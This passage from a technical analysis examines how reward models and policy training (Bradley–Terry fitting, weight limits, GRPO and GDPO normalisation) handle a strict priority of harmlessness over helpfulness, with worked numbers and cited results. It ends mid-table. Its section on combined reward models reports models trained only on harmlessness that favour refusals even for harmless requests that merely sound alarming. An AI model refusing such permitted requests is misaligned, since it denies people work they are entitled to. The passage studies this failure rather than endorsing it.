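- better on both, written (+,+);
- equal on level 1, better on level 2, written (0,+).

At the minimum of the loss, the differences between the predicted and the actual probabilities cancel out for each weight. This gives two equations:

σ(w₁ − w₂) + σ(w₁) + σ(w₁ + w₂) = 3 × 0.95

σ(w₁ + w₂) − σ(w₁ − w₂) + σ(w₂) = 0.95

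The solution is w₁ = 3.63 and w₂ = 1.63, a ratio of 2.2. The model gives the correct choice a probability of 88% for (+,−), 97% for (+,0), 99.5% for (+,+) and 84% for (0,+), when all four should be 95%. It ranks the options correctly in all four kinds of comparison, but a three-grade advantage on level 2 outweighs a one-grade advantage on level 1.

More accurate annotators do not solve this problem:

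| Error rate | w₁ | w₂ | Ratio | Predicted chance of the correct choice in a three-for-one conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.63 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 22% |
| 1% | 6.73 | 3.21 | 2.10 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 11.33 | 5.52 | 2.05 | 0.5% |

As errors become rarer, the weights grow and their ratio falls towards 2, which is the value of m + 1 in the error-free case. The model's predictions become more confident, including its wrong prediction for the three-for-one conflict.

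Changing the comparisons has a much larger effect. If the conflict pairs are three-for-one instead of one-for-one and the error rate is again 5%, the weights are 4.15 and 0.74, a ratio of 5.6. That is more than the error-free ratio of 4, but the predicted probability for tie-breaking pairs, which differ only on level 2, drops to 68%. The model therefore greatly underestimates how often annotators prefer the better of two equally safe answers.

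### Early stopping, weight decay and label smoothing

Developers usually limit the size of the weights themselves, whether or not the labels contain errors.

**Early stopping** ends training before the weights have grown very large. The weights grow as log t, where t is the number of training steps, so doubling them requires squaring the number of steps. Developers often stop when the loss on held-out data begins to rise, but Soudry and colleagues show that this can be far too soon. If the max-margin solution gets even one held-out example wrong, the held-out loss eventually grows in proportion to log t, because the model assigns more and more probability to the wrong label. In an image-recognition network they trained, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the held-out error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

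Stopping early does most harm when conflict pairs are rare. Suppose the model misranks a conflict pair that makes up one comparison in 10,000. That pair contributes about 1/10,000 to the gradient, while the contribution of a correctly ranked comparison shrinks as e^(−s), where s is its score difference. The common comparisons dominate until their score differences reach roughly ln 10,000, or 9.2. If training stops before that, the ratio stays close to what the common comparisons alone would produce. With a 1% error rate, the score difference that best fits the common comparisons is 4.6, far below 9.2, so the rare pair may never have much influence.

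Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, which gives the loss a finite minimum even for error-free data. If the penalty holds the length to 10, then with two levels of ten grades each, the smallest score difference is at most 10 times the normalised margin, or 0.995, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 73%. With three levels, it is at most 0.0995, which corresponds to 52.5%. Soudry and colleagues note that the direction of the weight vector matches the max-margin solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, but generally not with a larger penalty.

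**Label smoothing** replaces the target probability of 1 with a lower one, such as 0.95. The loss for a pair becomes

−0.95 · log σ(s) − 0.05 · log σ(−s),

which is exactly the average loss with annotators who err 5% of the time. Smoothing therefore produces the same weights of 3.63 and 1.63 from perfect labels. It also makes error-free lexicographic comparisons impossible to fit exactly, by the argument about three responses.

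A sufficiently flexible network can also remove the limit that annotator error places on reward differences. If each pair has only one label, its recorded agreement rate is always 0% or 100%. A network that memorises the labels, including the mistaken ones, can keep lowering the loss by widening the reward difference on every training pair.

### Deterministic preferences

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how the infinite score difference affects the policy. If annotators always prefer y to y′, Bradley–Terry requires an infinite difference in reward. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty then never produces y′, whatever the KL coefficient. Small samples can cause the same problem even when annotators don't always prefer y. If they prefer it with probability 80%, three independent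 comparisons all favour y about half the time.

In practice, reward models seem to avoid this extreme because training stops before they fully fit the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial because it keeps rewards finite and the policy near its starting point. The drawback for a lexicographic order is that the same underfitting that keeps the KL penalty effective also keeps the top-level weight small.

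"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes IPO, whose objective instead rewards a response by the probability that annotators prefer it to a random alternative. This win rate always lies between 0 and 1. If every response can appear as an alternative, it also preserves the lexicographic order of guaranteed outcomes, because a higher-ranked response beats everything that a lower-ranked one beats. The order is still preserved if annotators err at a constant rate below 50%. But the difference between two responses' win rates then depends only on how many alternatives rank between them. If A, B and C are equally likely alternatives and a response ties with itself, the error-free win rates are 5/6 for B, 1/2 for A and 1/6 for C. A gamble between B and C therefore has a higher expected win rate than a guaranteed A whenever the chance of C is below 50%.

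*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. It keeps Bradley–Terry but adds a KL term to the reward model's own training objective, so that the loss is lowest at a finite score difference. This stops scores from growing without limit, but bounding score differences also limits how much a lexicographic priority can outweigh the levels below it.

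### Networks and experiments

The formulas N^(K−i) and m + 1, and the fitted weights under annotator error, hold only for scores that are linear in the grades. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer and the on–off pattern of the network's units stops changing. A reward model's final layer is linear, so the theorem can apply to it once the rest of the network has stopped changing. The margin is then measured in the network's internal features, which need not correspond to severity or helpfulness.

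A model that can give each response any score is at the opposite extreme from a linear score. For error-free comparisons of every pair, its max-margin solution spaces the responses one unit apart in order of rank, so the helpful answer B scores 1, the refusal A scores 0 and the violation C scores −1. If all N^K combinations of grades occur once, these equally spaced scores match the linear solution up to a constant. With only A, B and C, the drop from the refusal to the violation is the same size as the drop from the helpful answer to the refusal, so the scores give the right order but don't show that the drop to the violation is a matter of safety.

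Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, trained single-score and two-level models on lexicographic comparisons of simulated cancer treatments. The first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and the second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 noisy comparisons, a linear Bradley–Terry score predicted 89.1% of new choices correctly, and the two-level model predicted 92.4%. Policies trained on these rewards beat the simulated clinicians' policy in 65.7% and 71.5% of comparisons, respectively.

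The gap in accuracy is modest, and the priority order may not explain all of it. The two-level model could also represent the threshold in the white blood cell count, which the linear score could not. In a control experiment where the true reward was a single weighted sum, the two models were about equally accurate, at 97.0% and 96.9%. But that reward had neither a priority order nor a threshold, so the control does not show how much each contributed to the gap.

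In another experiment, Hüyük and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons from ten ranked levels and fitted models with one to ten levels. Most of the improvement came from the first three levels, and there was none beyond the seventh. Low levels matter only when all the higher ones are nearly tied, so few comparisons contain information about the low levels.

They also fitted both models to about 2.5 million real comparisons from liver allocation in the United States, using each patient's need for a transplant and expected benefit from it, both measured in days of survival. The linear score gave need a weight of 0.0137 and benefit a weight of 0.0086, so about 104 extra days of benefit outweigh a 65-day difference in need. In the two-level model, almost no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This is closer to actual practice, in which hospitals receive organ offers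 according to how sick their patients are and consider benefit afterwards. A developer looking only at the linear weights would conclude that the two criteria trade off at a constant rate.

None of these experiments involves a language model, so it is uncertain how closely a large network follows the m + 1 rule. A direct test would train a language-model reward model on synthetic lexicographic comparisons and vary the largest sacrifice in the data. Such a test may already exist, but none of the papers above reports one.

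## How errors in the top-priority score affect the lower levels

Mistaken comparisons change the weights that a reward model learns. Even with the right weights, the model makes errors when it scores new responses. It might estimate a severity of 0.013 for one harmless response and −0.008 for another. This gap does not reflect a difference in harm, but it breaks the tie between the two responses, and the reward multiplies it by W.

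Suppose each estimate equals the true severity plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Responses A and B from the account-recovery example are both harmless, and B is more helpful by 0.5. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, so the reward ranks B above A with probability

Φ( 0.5 / (0.028 · W) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

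| Rule | Standard deviation of the error in the reward difference | Chance that B ranks above A |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1.05 | 0.03 | over 99.9% |
| W = 10 | 0.28 | 96% |
| W = 20 | 0.57 | 81% |
| W = 100 | 2.83 | 57% |
| W = 1,000 | 28.3 | 51% |
| Strict lexicographic order on estimated severity | – | 50% |

Two responses almost never have exactly the same estimated harm, so the strict order picks the one with the lower estimate, and helpfulness almost never affects the choice. Giving helpfulness an infinitesimal weight has the same result. A small finite weight is therefore better than the strict order it approximates for choosing between harmless responses, because it lets helpfulness count.

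*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the action that a deterministic optimal policy takes. A lexicographic order uses level 2 only when level 1 is tied, so small errors in the level 1 score can change the choice in the same cases where level 2 should decide it.

Having more candidates to choose from does not help. If helpfulness among harmless candidates is roughly normal with standard deviation τ, and σ is the standard deviation of the severity error, then picking the candidate with the highest reward achieves only a fraction

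τ / √(τ² + W²σ²)

of the improvement over a random candidate that picking by helpfulness alone would achieve. With τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, this is 71% at W = 10 and 10% at W = 100, however many candidates there are.

Errors that two responses share cancel out when the responses are compared. If the errors for A and B have a correlation of 0.9, then at W = 100, B wins 71% of the time instead of 57%. Averaging independent estimates also helps, but it would take 100 of them to make W = 100 as reliable as W = 10 is with one.

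Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change rankings, because it enlarges real differences and errors equally. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded each response for every other response to the same prompt that it beat, and varied the number of points per win. Results were stable between 0.05 and 0.5 points and got gradually worse above 1. *RRC* suggests that large values may amplify noise. Another possible reason is that the points per win sometimes acted as a weight, because the reward also included a fixed point for correct formatting when the policy reasoned before answering. With eight responses per prompt and 10 points per win, a response could earn 70 points for wins, and the formatting point would hardly matter.

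Errors in real reward models also depend on wording. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used a language model to paraphrase prompts and responses, then tested whether reward models still preferred the right response. For a model with standard training, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on safety comparisons by 11.8 percentage points. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced this drop to 3.9 points, but also lowered accuracy on the original safety comparisons from 84.6% to 78.9%. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, but where the meaning stayed the same, a reversed ranking means that wording alone moved the score difference by more than the original gap between the safe and unsafe responses.

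### The usable window for W

W has to be large enough for severity to override helpfulness, but small enough for the helpfulness differences that matter to survive the errors. Let g be the gap in severity, R the range of helpfulness, and d the smallest helpfulness difference that the designer cares about. For the reward to rank a pair correctly at least 95% of the time, the true difference in reward must be at least 1.645 times the standard deviation of its error, which is W·σ·√2. Writing ε for 1.645·σ·√2, there are two conditions:

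- The safer response must win even at the largest possible loss of helpfulness, so W·g − R ≥ W·ε.
- The more helpful of two equally safe responses must win, so d ≥ W·ε.

Together they give the usable window:

R / (g − ε) ≤ W ≤ d / ε.

Without errors, ε is zero, the lower limit is the familiar range divided by gap, and there is no upper limit. With errors, the window exists only if

g / ε ≥ 1 + R / d.

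In the running example, g and R are both 1, so the gap must be at least 3 times ε to preserve helpfulness differences of 0.5, and at least 11 times ε to preserve differences of 0.1.

| Error σ | Smallest helpfulness difference that matters | Lower limit on W | Upper limit on W | Is there a window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 10.7 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 0.9 | No |
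| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.1 | No |

A finer severity scale can also leave no workable value of W. If graders use tenths, the smallest gap between severity scores falls to 0.1. With an error of 0.02, W would then have to be at least 18.7 for the smallest severity differences to take priority over helpfulness, but at most 10.7 to preserve a helpfulness difference of 0.5. Errors in the helpfulness score, which these formulas leave out, further narrow the range of workable weights.

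Adding levels makes the accuracy requirement much stricter. With three levels of ten grades and weights of 100, 10 and 1, the top-level error ε must be at most a hundredth of a grade, or it can outweigh a one-grade difference on the lowest level.

The window above assumes known outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the weights need to be larger. At the upper limit, W = d/ε, the agent accepts an added violation probability of up to ε for a gain of d. With an error of 0.02, it accepts up to about 4.7% for a gain of 0.5. Lowering this probability to 0.1% would require W = 500, and the error would have to shrink to about 0.0004 for the reward still to rank A and B correctly 95% of the time. A designer can lower W, improve the severity estimate, or use a tolerance that treats small differences in estimated severity as ties.

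*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a related test of 102 questions that each have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the margin between right and wrong answers larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers. The 21 top-ranked models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. The model with the best overall average scored 96.7 on safety but 81.2 on this test.

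The test concerns correctness instead of safety, and its margin requirement is weaker than the window's. The gap between right and wrong answers only has to exceed the spread among right answers. A weighted reward needs a gap several times larger than its errors, because after weighting, every difference in helpfulness must be larger than the errors and smaller than the gap.

### Smooth scores and the violation boundary

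Even a severity score with no random error may be unable to jump from 0 to 1 where responses become harmful. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most some constant K per unit of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) pictures this as a graph that stays between two lines with slopes K and −K. Such a function cannot rise from 0 to 1 over a distance shorter than 1/K. The final layer of a reward model is linear, so its score is Lipschitz continuous in the features that feed that layer, with K equal to the length of the layer's weight vector.

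Imagine a series of responses to the locked-account request, each with slightly more detail than the last. Let x be how far a response is past the point where a stranger could use it to break in. True severity is 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. If estimated severity can rise by at most 10 per unit of x, it needs an interval at least 0.1 wide to go from 0 to 1. Suppose it rises steadily from 0 at x = −0.05 to 1 at x = 0.05.

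Harmless responses inside this zone no longer tie. Those at x = −0.04 and x = −0.02 have estimated severities of 0.1 and 0.3. At W = 10, the second is penalized 2 points more than the first, which is more than any difference in helpfulness could make up. The vaguer answer therefore gets the higher reward, although both are safe.

A harmful response just past the boundary gets too small a penalty. Responses at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01 have estimated severities of 0.4 and 0.6. With W = 1.05, the harmful one scores higher overall if it is more helpful by more than 0.21. Raising W to 10 fixes this pair, but pairs less than 0.01 apart can still be misordered. Throughout the zone, a one-unit change in x affects the total score as much as 10·W units of helpfulness. Estimated severities on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no finite weight gives harmlessness strict priority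 there.

If the limit K applies to the whole reward, raising the weight W widens the zone, because a drop of W must span a distance of at least W/K. With K = 100, this minimum distance is 0.1 for W = 10 and 10 for W = 1,000.

*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) discusses the same difficulty for a robot near a cliff, where a small step to the side can end any chance of reaching its goal. Modeling the cliff as a steep but continuous slope may make K too large to be practical. If the cliffs' locations are known, one can instead divide the terrain into regions and let the value jump between them. Doing this for a language model would require knowing the boundary of harm in advance, which the severity score is supposed to estimate.

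*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured how fast several trained reward functions change as an image generator forms images. It divided changes in reward by distances in the generator's internal space. The largest ratio for each reward function was between 0.0018 and 0.0025. At 0.0025, the reward would need at least 400 units of distance to change by 1. Sampling can miss places where the reward changes faster, so these ratios are estimates of K and not guaranteed upper limits.

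The result may not carry over to text. Adding the word "not" can turn an instruction into a warning. A network may represent the two sentences very differently, but it has to learn to do so, and the paraphrase results suggest that scores can also change a great deal when the meaning stays the same.

### Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova also tested how their single-purpose and combined reward models, all with at most 1.7 billion parameters, score refusals. The table shows the average share of comparisons in which each kind of model scored the right response higher.

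| Right response | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Answering a harmless request that sounds alarming | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

If the combined models gave harmlessness strict priority and detected harm reliably, they would almost always score refusing a dangerous request above complying with it. They did so less than half the time, and far less often than for offensive requests. The weight on harm may have been too small, or the models may have failed to detect the danger.

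The results from the models trained only on harmlessness are inconclusive. These models scored refusals higher for 95.8% of dangerous requests, but also for 94% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, so they may simply have learned to score refusals higher in general.

The study did not test whether a reward model can learn a strict priority. No part of the combined models' training gave harmlessness priority. Their low accuracy on dangerous requests shows that mixing the two kinds of data does not by itself produce that priority.

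Even when the combined models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-purpose models. If mixing the data shrinks the gap between safe and unsafe responses more than it shrinks the errors, it narrows the usable window of weights. Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure the errors separately.

They also looked for neurons that were especially active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models had about 50% of these neurons in common, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one value lowered it by at most 1.2 points. When the shared neurons' activity was copied into the combined models, activity from the helpfulness models and activity from the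 harmlessness models tended to push behaviour on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions. This pattern was weak on helpfulness tasks.

Shared neurons could make errors in estimated severity depend on helpfulness, which is worse than random error. Suppose estimated severity rises by 0.02 for every unit of helpfulness, even among harmless responses. The reward for a harmless response is then

h − W · 0.02 · h = (1 − 0.02·W) · h.

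Above W = 50, the less helpful of two harmless responses, A, gets the higher reward. At W = 100, with the earlier random error added, B would score higher than A only 43% of the time. Averaging more estimates with the same bias would lower this percentage further.

### A reward model trained to order violations by severity

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) studied how accurately a model can judge severity. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to read a safety policy and a conversation, then score how safe the last response is under that policy. The score is the log-odds that the model labels the response safe.

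Many training examples pair the same conversation with a stricter and a more lenient version of a rule, and the score should be lower under the stricter one. A language model created these versions by listing types of violation from most to least severe and writing rules that banned more or fewer of them. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair of rules only if they were 95% confident that the stricter rule caught more than 95% of what the lenient one caught. They also checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85%.

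The table shows how often the model identified the safer item in a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The BeaverTails and WildGuardMix pairs compare rules, while the SafeRLHF pairs compare responses.

| Model | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.5% | 64.2% | 59.8% |
| Full training | 78.2% | 76.3% | 64.8% |
| Training without the invented policy categories | 76.2% | 76.6% | 65.7% |

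Training on severity pairs clearly helped. The invented categories, which teach the model to follow unfamiliar policies, made little difference to accuracy on this test. The rule comparisons came from the same procedure as the training data, so accuracy might be lower on comparisons constructed differently.

These accuracies are too low to give a usable window if every small step in severity must be respected. If the errors are normal and all steps are the same size, an accuracy of 78.2% means the gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the error in the difference. That ratio would have to be 4.9 to preserve helpfulness differences of 0.5. Wrong labels may explain part of the shortfall. If 15% of the test labels were reversed at random, the model's true accuracy would be about 90%, but the ratio would still be only 1.3.

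The model is much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was between 0.91 and 0.95 on three of the four test sets and 0.76 on the fourth. A weight might therefore work for separating safe responses from unsafe ones, even if it fails for fine grades of severity.

If the score were an accurate probability of violation, scores of 0.01 and 0.02 would reflect a real difference in risk, and a lexicographic order should rank responses by it. A standard measure of the gap between predicted and actual frequencies gave 0.017, 0.047 and 0.076 on three data sets. The lowest is close to the error of 0.02 assumed above, but the measure averages over many responses, so errors on individual responses could be larger.

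Jiang and colleagues also tried to force larger score differences between stricter and more lenient rules. In a smaller model, requiring a margin of 1 lowered the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.81 on BeaverTails and from 0.89 to 0.76 on a set of unfamiliar policies. They explain that their filtering identifies which rule is stricter but not by how much, so the data don't justify a fixed margin. A designer who uses margins to increase the weight on severity could face the same problem.

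In another test, the policy contained one clause forbidding a kind of content and another allowing it. For violent content, the model labeled 94.6% of responses unsafe under the prohibition alone, 0.6% under the permission alone and 31.9% under both. Strict priority for prohibitions would have kept the rate near 94.6%. But the policy did not specify which clause took priority, so the test does not show whether the model can follow a stated priority.

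None of these tests involves a trade-off between severity and helpfulness, because the model scores only safety. When Jiang and colleagues use the score to train other language models, they multiply it by a helpfulness score. A product allows trade-offs, since a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety. Their main evaluation measure also multiplies the two. One training method gave the following results under a policy for an Arab book publisher.

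| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' reward model | 0.766 | 4.75 | 3.60 |
| The same language model before training | 0.916 | 3.80 | 3.48 |

With this training method, the combined score favoured the less safe result under all five policies tested, so a lexicographic order with safety first would have reversed the ranking every time.

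## What policy training does with a heavily weighted reward

If a reward model scores every response exactly as r = h − W·v with a large W, the policy that maximises the training objective almost never produces a violation, and its compliant responses are as helpful as they would be with a small W. In practice, training works from small samples and rescales the rewards, and both steps can obscure differences in helpfulness.

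### The exact optimum

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective J(π) is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy does worse.

Suppose severity is either 0 or 1. Since h is at most 1, the factor e^(r/β) is at most e^((1−W)/β) for a violating response. For a compliant response it is at least 1. Therefore

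odds of a violation under π* ≤ odds under π₀ × e^((1−W)/β).

The table shows the factor that multiplies the starting odds.

| W | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁰ | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.00005 |

With β = 0.1, a weight of 2.1 is enough to cut a 5% violation rate to below one in a million. The rate never reaches zero if the starting policy ever violates, because the odds of a violation are also at least the starting odds times e^(−(1+W)/β).

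These figures apply to responses whose severity is certain. Uncertain violations still require much larger weights, since a 1% risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.021 at W = 2.1.

At the optimum, W affects the total probability of compliant responses but not their relative probabilities, because their reward is just h. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C from the account-recovery example probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and β is 0.1.

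| W | A (refusal) | B (helpful) | C (violation) | Share of B among compliant responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 19.7% | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 96.1% | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| 1.05 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.01% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 98.7% | about 10⁻⁴¹% | 98.7% |

Errors in estimated severity change this, as they did for ranking. If the severity estimate for B is 0.02 too high, a weight of 25 turns that error into a penalty of 0.5, which cancels B's 0.5 lead over A in helpfulness.

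### Group-normalised training

A developer cannot compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Training instead samples responses and adjusts the policy a little at a time. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which handles each prompt as follows:

1. The policy generates a group of G responses.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage: A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero.
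4. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with positive advantages and lowers it in responses with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too fast.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives this formula with a standard deviation that divides by G, as the examples below do. GRPO can include the KL penalty as a separate term, but some developers leave it out. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) states the objective with the penalty and then sets its coefficient β to 0. Without the penalty, the exact optimum is whichever response scores highest.

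With W = 100, a group of four responses might include one that violates the constraint and has no helpfulness, scoring −100, and three that comply, scoring 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is −24.6 and the standard deviation is 43.5, so the normalized advantages are about −1.73, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59. Training reinforces the useless compliant response almost as strongly as the best one. If the group contained only the three compliant responses, their advantages would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and training would discourage the useless one.

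| W | Violation | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | Difference between best and worst compliant response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.52 | −0.17 | 0.51 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 10 | −1.727 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 100 | −1.732 | 0.566 | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | −1.732 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.0023 |

Raising W from 10 to 1,000 changes the violating response's advantage by only about 0.3%, but divides the helpfulness signal by almost 100. Clipping rewards at ±10 would reproduce the values in the row for W = 10. In a group of two responses, the advantages are always −1 and 1 unless the rewards tie, so W affects only which response gets the 1.

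Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule. When a developer adds weighted rewards before normalising them, each reward's effective weight is

its weight × its standard deviation in the group / the standard deviation of the sum.

In the group above, raising W from 10 to 100 increases the effective weight of severity from 0.95 to 0.995 and reduces that of helpfulness from 0.09 to 0.0095. As W grows, the effective weight of severity approaches 1 because severity accounts for nearly all the variation in the sum.

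Within a group, the ratio between the two penalties is still W to 1, because every term has the same denominator. The distortion arises because each update averages over many groups with different denominators. At W = 100, the helpfulness signal from a group without violations is about 100 times as strong as that from a group with one violation, so the policy learns helpfulness mainly from groups without violations.

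Groups without violations can be scarce on the prompts that most need careful answers. If 5% of the policy's responses to a prompt are violations, 66% of groups of 8 responses and 44% of groups of 16 have none. Those shares fall to 17% and 3% if 20% of responses are violations.

When every response in a group violates the constraint, subtracting the group's mean reward removes the penalty they share. Rewards of −100, −99.5 and −99 give the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1, so training makes the most helpful violation more likely, however large the weight W is.

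A small weight can also cause problems. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies noise. At W = 1.05, a compliant response with h = 0 outscores a violation with h = 1 by only 0.05. In a group of two, normalisation turns their scores into 1 and −1. If estimated severity has a standard error of 0.02, the violation scores higher about 5% of the time, and training then favours it as strongly as it would otherwise favour the compliant response.

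### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, examines how GRPO handles several rewards. Its simplest case has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71. (The paper's standard deviation divides by G − 1; dividing by G would give −1 and 1.) The pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all give zero. Liu and colleagues argue that (0, 2) should produce a stronger signal than (0, 1), because the better response passes both tests instead of one.

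Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ.

It then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Before this last step, the pair (0, 1) still gives −0.71 and 0.71, but (0, 2) gives −1.41 and 1.41.

Liu and colleagues give another, less convincing example in which two responses pass only the first test and a third passes only the second. All three have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them advantages of zero. Their claim that GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages holds only if the two rewards have different weights, as they would under a priority order. The normalised rewards are exact opposites here, so they cancel if the weights are equal.

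In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to continuous rewards. They prove that with GRPO, a response's rewards affect its advantage only through their total, if the other responses stay the same. This is correct for a designer who wants a weighted sum, since equal totals then mean equally good responses, but a lexicographic order depends on the individual rewards, which can't be recovered from the total alone.

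In the group with W = 100, normalising severity and helpfulness separately and weighting them equally gives advantages of −2.64, −0.33, 0.88 and 2.09. Training now discourages the useless response and clearly favours the best one.

This benefit disappears if the developer gives severity a weight of 100 after normalisation. When half the groups in a batch include both violating and compliant responses, the batch-wide standard deviation is then about 71. Dividing by it shrinks the helpfulness signal in every group, including those without violations.

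### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained small language models to use software tools. One reward scored the format of the output as 0 or 1, and the other scored the correctness of the tool calls from −3 to 3. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
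| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is small but consistent. Without the division, the model learned to call tools but never learned the format, scoring 0%. This may be because the correctness reward has a wider range, which acts like a weight of 6.

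The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
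| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. GDPO had fewer over-long responses in all fifteen. On AIME, training for short answers with either method lowered every model's accuracy.

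When training the smallest model, GRPO and GDPO both reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, whereas GRPO began to get worse after about 400 steps. Under both methods, the model learned the easier reward first. Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights did not reliably alter this preference, so they tested rewards that depend on one another.

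*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit in image generation. With GDPO, training on both faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone, which improved it by 6.8%.

None of these tasks includes a safety priority or a weight of 100. The results show that separate normalisation helps a model learn two rewards together, not that it makes one reward override the other.

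### Separately normalised safety can be outweighed

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety failures cannot be traded against task progress, so they keep safety out of the sum of normalised rewards. If safety were included, a violating response could still receive a positive total advantage. This can happen, for example, when two responses in a group of four violate and two comply, and all score 0.2 for helpfulness except one violating response, which scores 1.

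| Response | Advantage on severity | Advantage on helpfulness | Sum |
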